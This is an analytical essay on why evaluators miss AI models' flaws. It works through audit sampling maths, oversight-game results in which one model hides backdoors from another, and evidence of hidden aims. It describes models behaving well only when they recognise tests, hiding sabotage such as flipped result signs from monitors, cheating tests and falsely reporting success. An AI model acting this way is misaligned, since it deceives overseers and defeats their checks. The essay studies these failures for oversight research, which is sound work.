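Wen and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for the view that evaluator limits decide what goes undetected. Their small reading model did no better than chance on questions that people had already settled without a time limit. Yet after the model was trained, evaluators working under a time limit approved 65% to 70% of its wrong answers. Approval rose during training, but correctness hardly improved. Evaluators also became more confident in their mistakes, approving more wrong answers with full confidence and more wrong programs with 75% confidence.

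A weak model fooled people who had more information than the model had in training. That finding holds even if, as one could object, the training was faulty, though faulty training would undermine the explanation of why approval rose.

A better reply is that detection varies with evaluators' time and skill. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, for instance, more advanced programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Evaluators with more time or skill seem to have a higher threshold, as the second view predicts.

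Experiments that measure missed flaws can include only flaws that somebody, or some set of tests, could find, because researchers need a gold label showing that the output was wrong before they can count a miss. Defenders of the second view can point out that all the flaws in these experiments were findable, but that is little evidence of how common flaws that nobody can find are.

The labels in the reading task also came from people who answered the questions themselves, which shows that the answers could be found. Most people who had just read a persuasive argument for the wrong answer would probably find the right one given another half hour, but the labels don't show that.

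A missing tool is also easy to mistake for a lack of ability. AISI, the institute where Bowkis and colleagues work, describes cases in which a model may be more capable than its judges, such as when it writes code and they can't tell from reading it how it will run. But the judges could run the code, which might show them how it behaves, at least on the inputs they try, without making them any more capable.

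### Catching a flaw and learning that a model is unreliable

Evaluators who miss most of a model's mistakes can still learn that the model is unreliable, because they have to find only one flaw somewhere in a sample of its work. But to reject a particular faulty program, they have to find the flaw in that program.

Suppose an auditor checks 50 outputs chosen at random, a share $f$ of all outputs is flawed, and the auditor finds each flaw with probability $q$. If the outputs are independent and the auditor raises no false alarms, the chance of finding at least one flaw is

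$$1-(1-fq)^{50}.$$

The table compares a good auditor, who finds 90% of flaws, with a poor one, who finds 30%. The poor auditor does about as well as Wen and colleagues' evaluators did on the trained model's wrong answers.

| Share of outputs flawed | Auditor finds 90% of flaws | Auditor finds 30% of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 90% | 53% |
| 1% | 36% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 4.4% | 1.5% |

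The top row resembles the reading task. An auditor who misses 70% of wrong answers would still almost certainly catch a model that is wrong half the time. This favours the second view, since a model that weak seems unlikely to keep passing as reliable.

But the poor auditor would underestimate the model's error rate. They would find seven or eight of the 25 wrong answers in the sample and might conclude that the model is wrong 15% of the time. An auditor who knew about the 70% miss rate could correct for it by dividing 15% by 0.3 to get the true rate of 50%. However, an auditor can know their miss rate only after being tested on outputs with gold labels.

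This calculation doesn't help raters who supply training data. Knowing that a model is unreliable helps a developer decide whether to release it, but a rater needs to know which of two answers is wrong.

### Why rare and selectively placed flaws escape

At the bottom of the table, the auditor's skill hardly matters because most samples of 50 outputs don't contain a flaw. When one output in a thousand is flawed, a perfect auditor would have a 4.9% chance of finding a flaw in a sample that size, compared with 4.4% for an auditor who misses a tenth of flaws. The second auditor would have to check about 2,560 outputs for a 90% chance of finding at least one. At ten minutes per program, that would take about 426 hours, or more than ten working weeks. Ten minutes was not nearly enough for the students in Wen and colleagues' study to find 90% of flaws.

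A clean audit is therefore weak reassurance. If the good auditor finds no flaws in 50 outputs, that rules out only flaw rates above about 6.5%, at the 95% confidence level. A model with a flaw rate of 0.1% would nearly always pass, and if people used it a million times a day, it would produce a thousand flawed outputs.

Flaws can also be rare overall but common in one kind of work. Suppose a model makes mistakes only when converting old databases, which is 1% of its work, and gets 5% of those conversions wrong. A random audit of 50 outputs would have about a 2.5% chance of finding a mistake, while an audit of 50 database conversions would have about a 92% chance. The second audit takes no more time, but the auditor needs a reason to focus on database conversions.

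Such a pattern can arise without anyone intending it, because developers test common requests most and so fix mistakes on those first. A model could also place flaws deliberately, by behaving well whenever it recognises a test. A larger audit would not help then, as long as the model could tell it from ordinary use. Hubinger sees signs that models are getting better at recognising tests, and considers this a reason to expect misaligned models to hide more successfully in future.

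The calculation also assumes that each flaw has the same chance of being noticed. Suppose instead that the auditor always notices the kinds of flaw that make up 90% of the total and never notices the rest. The average detection rate is still 90%, and the first audit still has a 90% chance of finding something when 5% of outputs are flawed. After the developer fixes every flaw of the kinds the auditor notices, 0.5% of outputs are still flawed. The same auditor will never find those flaws, no matter how many outputs the next audit covers, but a different auditor or a different kind of test might find them immediately.

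A weak model could, in principle, keep some of its flaws without deceiving anyone. This can happen if its developers fix only the flaws that the same evaluators can see, and stop when those evaluators find no more. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about large bodies of research. Ten papers may each seem to show that the next model isn't scheming, but if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption about how models behave, together they provide little more evidence than one.

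Some flaws that escape every check show up in use. Garriga-Alonso compares this to engineers learning from a bridge collapse and building the next bridge better. Bowkis and colleagues agree that later work usually corrects earlier mistakes. Physicists believed for decades in the luminiferous aether, a substance that supposedly carried light waves, until experiment and theory forced them to give it up. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that assessments of whether a very powerful AI system is safe to release can't rely on later correction, because the release could do catastrophic harm before anyone discovers the mistake.

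Even with ordinary software, use exposes only the flaws that somebody notices and traces to their cause. Users will soon complain if a program crashes, but it may leave refunds out of a total for years without anyone noticing.

### What a more able model changes

A more able model usually makes fewer mistakes, and the obvious ones tend to disappear first, so the remaining flaws are harder to find. If a new model lowers the share of flawed outputs from 5% to 0.1%, users are much better off, but the chance that the audit of 50 outputs finds a flaw falls from 90% to about 4%, even if the remaining flaws are no subtler.

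A model can also take on work that its evaluators don't understand. According to the second view, this is where evaluators will keep failing, and more time alone may no longer raise the threshold. A reader who has never studied algebraic geometry won't find the gap in a research proof by reading it for another week. The reader could spend years learning the subject or hire someone who knows it, but neither would work if the argument is beyond every human expert.

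Ability also helps evaluators, because a better model can be a better critic. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured both effects with AI models in both roles. One model, the Houdini, tried to get something past another, the Guard. They gave each model a rating for each role in each game, using the Elo system from chess. If the ratings are $E_G$ and $E_H$, the chance that the Guard wins is

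$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

When a Guard and a Houdini have equal ratings, each wins half the time. A Guard rated 400 points higher still loses about one game in eleven. The formula gives a simple version of the detection threshold if each game the Guard loses counts as a missed flaw. If people will tolerate missing 25% of flaws, a Houdini crosses the threshold at 191 points below the Guard. The threshold equals the Guard's rating only if people will tolerate missing half. So a model that is somewhat worse at hiding flaws than its evaluator is at finding them can still succeed often enough to matter.

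These ratings measure skill at one game, and the effect of general ability on that skill differed between games. In a debate game, where the Guard was the judge, general ability helped the judges but not the debaters. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini had to hide a malicious change in a program so that the program still passed its tests, gave a wrong answer on an input the Houdini chose, and didn't make the Guard suspicious. General ability helped the Houdinis more than the Guards in this game. More able Houdinis won more often because more of their altered programs worked as planned, but their working programs were no more likely to fool the Guard than those of less able Houdinis.

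That last result is a reason not to assume that a more capable model always hides things better. It is also limited, because Engels and colleagues say many of the changes were obvious to humans, and attacks on real software can involve several files.

They also estimated how well a chain of models could work, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. This is close to Garriga-Alonso's plan. When the strongest model was 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the estimated chance that every step succeeded was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for a simulated escape by an AI system. Since the gap was the same each time, the difference came from the task. These were games between models available in early 2025, so the percentages are poor forecasts, but they are good evidence that relative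 ability alone doesn't determine whether oversight succeeds.

Hubinger and Garriga-Alonso disagree about how large each step in such a chain will be. Hubinger argues that AI progress is exponential, so each new model will be further ahead of the one checking it. He cites the evaluation group METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete. Another commenter, who had worked on an index that combines many benchmarks, replied that this depends on the unit. Task length grows exponentially, but its logarithm grows linearly, as does the index. Neither unit directly measures how many of the new model's flaws the old one would miss, which is what matters here.

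People and models can also help each other because they are good at different things. A commenter on Hubinger's post describes transcripts from an experiment in which people questioned a 2022 model about a story that only the model had read. In one transcript, the model suggested an answer and quoted the right part of the story when the person asked for the supporting passage. The person, whose judgement was better than the model's, saw that the passage supported a different answer. Other commenters doubt that such teamwork would still help once models are better than people at every part of a task.

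### What current models change

The newest models strain the time available for checking partly because they do more work. OpenAI says its AI agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). If those researchers spent all their time checking the agents' work, they would have 20 minutes for each hour of it, and if they spent a quarter of their time, they would have five. These figures assume that an agent's "day" contains about as much to check as a person's, which OpenAI may not mean. But the amount of work would be a problem even if the agents were no more able than the researchers.

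Current models also do more work that few people can judge. In November 2025, Hubinger wrote that people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing it directly, and he was probably right about most of their work. Less than a year later, GPT-6 Astra solved most of the research problems in the third *First Proof* batch, with proofs that only specialists could judge.

On other tasks, evaluators' limits now matter less because success doesn't depend on a person's opinion. In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic described agents that tried to reduce known failures, such as deception, for which public benchmarks already exist. They argue that an objective benchmark makes this safer than research in which a fallible human could let errors pass. That is reasonable for the situations the benchmark covers, but a model may improve its score without becoming more honest in others. Carlsmith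 (2025) makes a similar distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He is fairly optimistic about evaluating empirical alignment research because people have a good record with ordinary science.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a proposal that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable models may become relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards before anyone passes each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. This makes the proposal much closer to a detection threshold than to a fixed ceiling on ability, although at first it seems to support the second view.

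Their suggested measure, *perplexity*, fits this idea poorly because it describes only the model, scoring how well it predicts text. If two companies had models with the same score, but one had a large staff of reviewers and good tools and the other had neither, the second would miss far more flaws. According to Constantin, the proposal also doesn't specify where the first limit should be or who would check that companies respect it.

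### From missed mistakes to hidden aims

Evaluators can miss many of a model's mistakes even when the model isn't hiding them, and a model that hides mistakes doesn't necessarily have different goals from its developers. People also miss mistakes that no AI system made. In Mousavi and colleagues' study, most of the developers missed the flaws in insecure code they had written themselves.

A single missed mistake is only weak evidence that a model is deliberately concealing flaws. Suppose, using invented numbers, that evaluators miss 48% of the flaws in an honest model's work and 60% of those in the work of a model that conceals them. If they initially put the chance of concealment at 1%, learning that they missed a particular flaw should raise it to about 1.2%. The result will be similar whenever honest mistakes are also easy to miss.

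Behaviour that looks dishonest is better evidence of a hidden aim, but a model can behave this way without one. Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from Redwood Research, describes AI systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on large or difficult tasks. He calls this misalignment "in a mundane behavioral sense". A participant in the discussion of the piece agrees that current AI systems are very unlikely to be scheming. A model could learn to oversell from raters who rewarded work that looked finished, without having any plan beyond the task.

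Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Because the tasks were impossible, evaluators could tell that any report of success was false without having to find a subtle flaw. The same false report would be much harder to recognise on a task that might be possible.

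Sabotage and honest error can also look identical. Hubinger worries about a model that corrupts safety research by flipping the sign of a result, so that a harmful effect looks beneficial. A tired researcher can do the same by accident. The change takes little ability, and the model might not need to reason about it in writing, where a monitor could read it.

Looking at many sign errors together could help show whether they were accidental. If they were, about half should make the next model look safer and half more dangerous. If nine out of ten made it look safer, chance would be an unlikely explanation, since ten coin tosses give at least nine heads only about 1% of the time. But reviewers may have caused the pattern, because people tend to recheck surprising results and accept expected ones. If reviewers expected the model to be safe, they would have caught more of the errors that made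 it look dangerous. To rule this out, someone would have to recheck all the results equally carefully.

Missed mistakes show that a model with bad aims could get some harmful work past the same evaluators, which makes a clean record less reassuring. Hubinger notes that the misaligned behaviour found so far has been easy to detect, often because the model wrote its reasons down. Current models may be bad at hiding such behaviour, but people would find the easy cases first anyway, so we can't tell from the known cases how many hard ones are missing.
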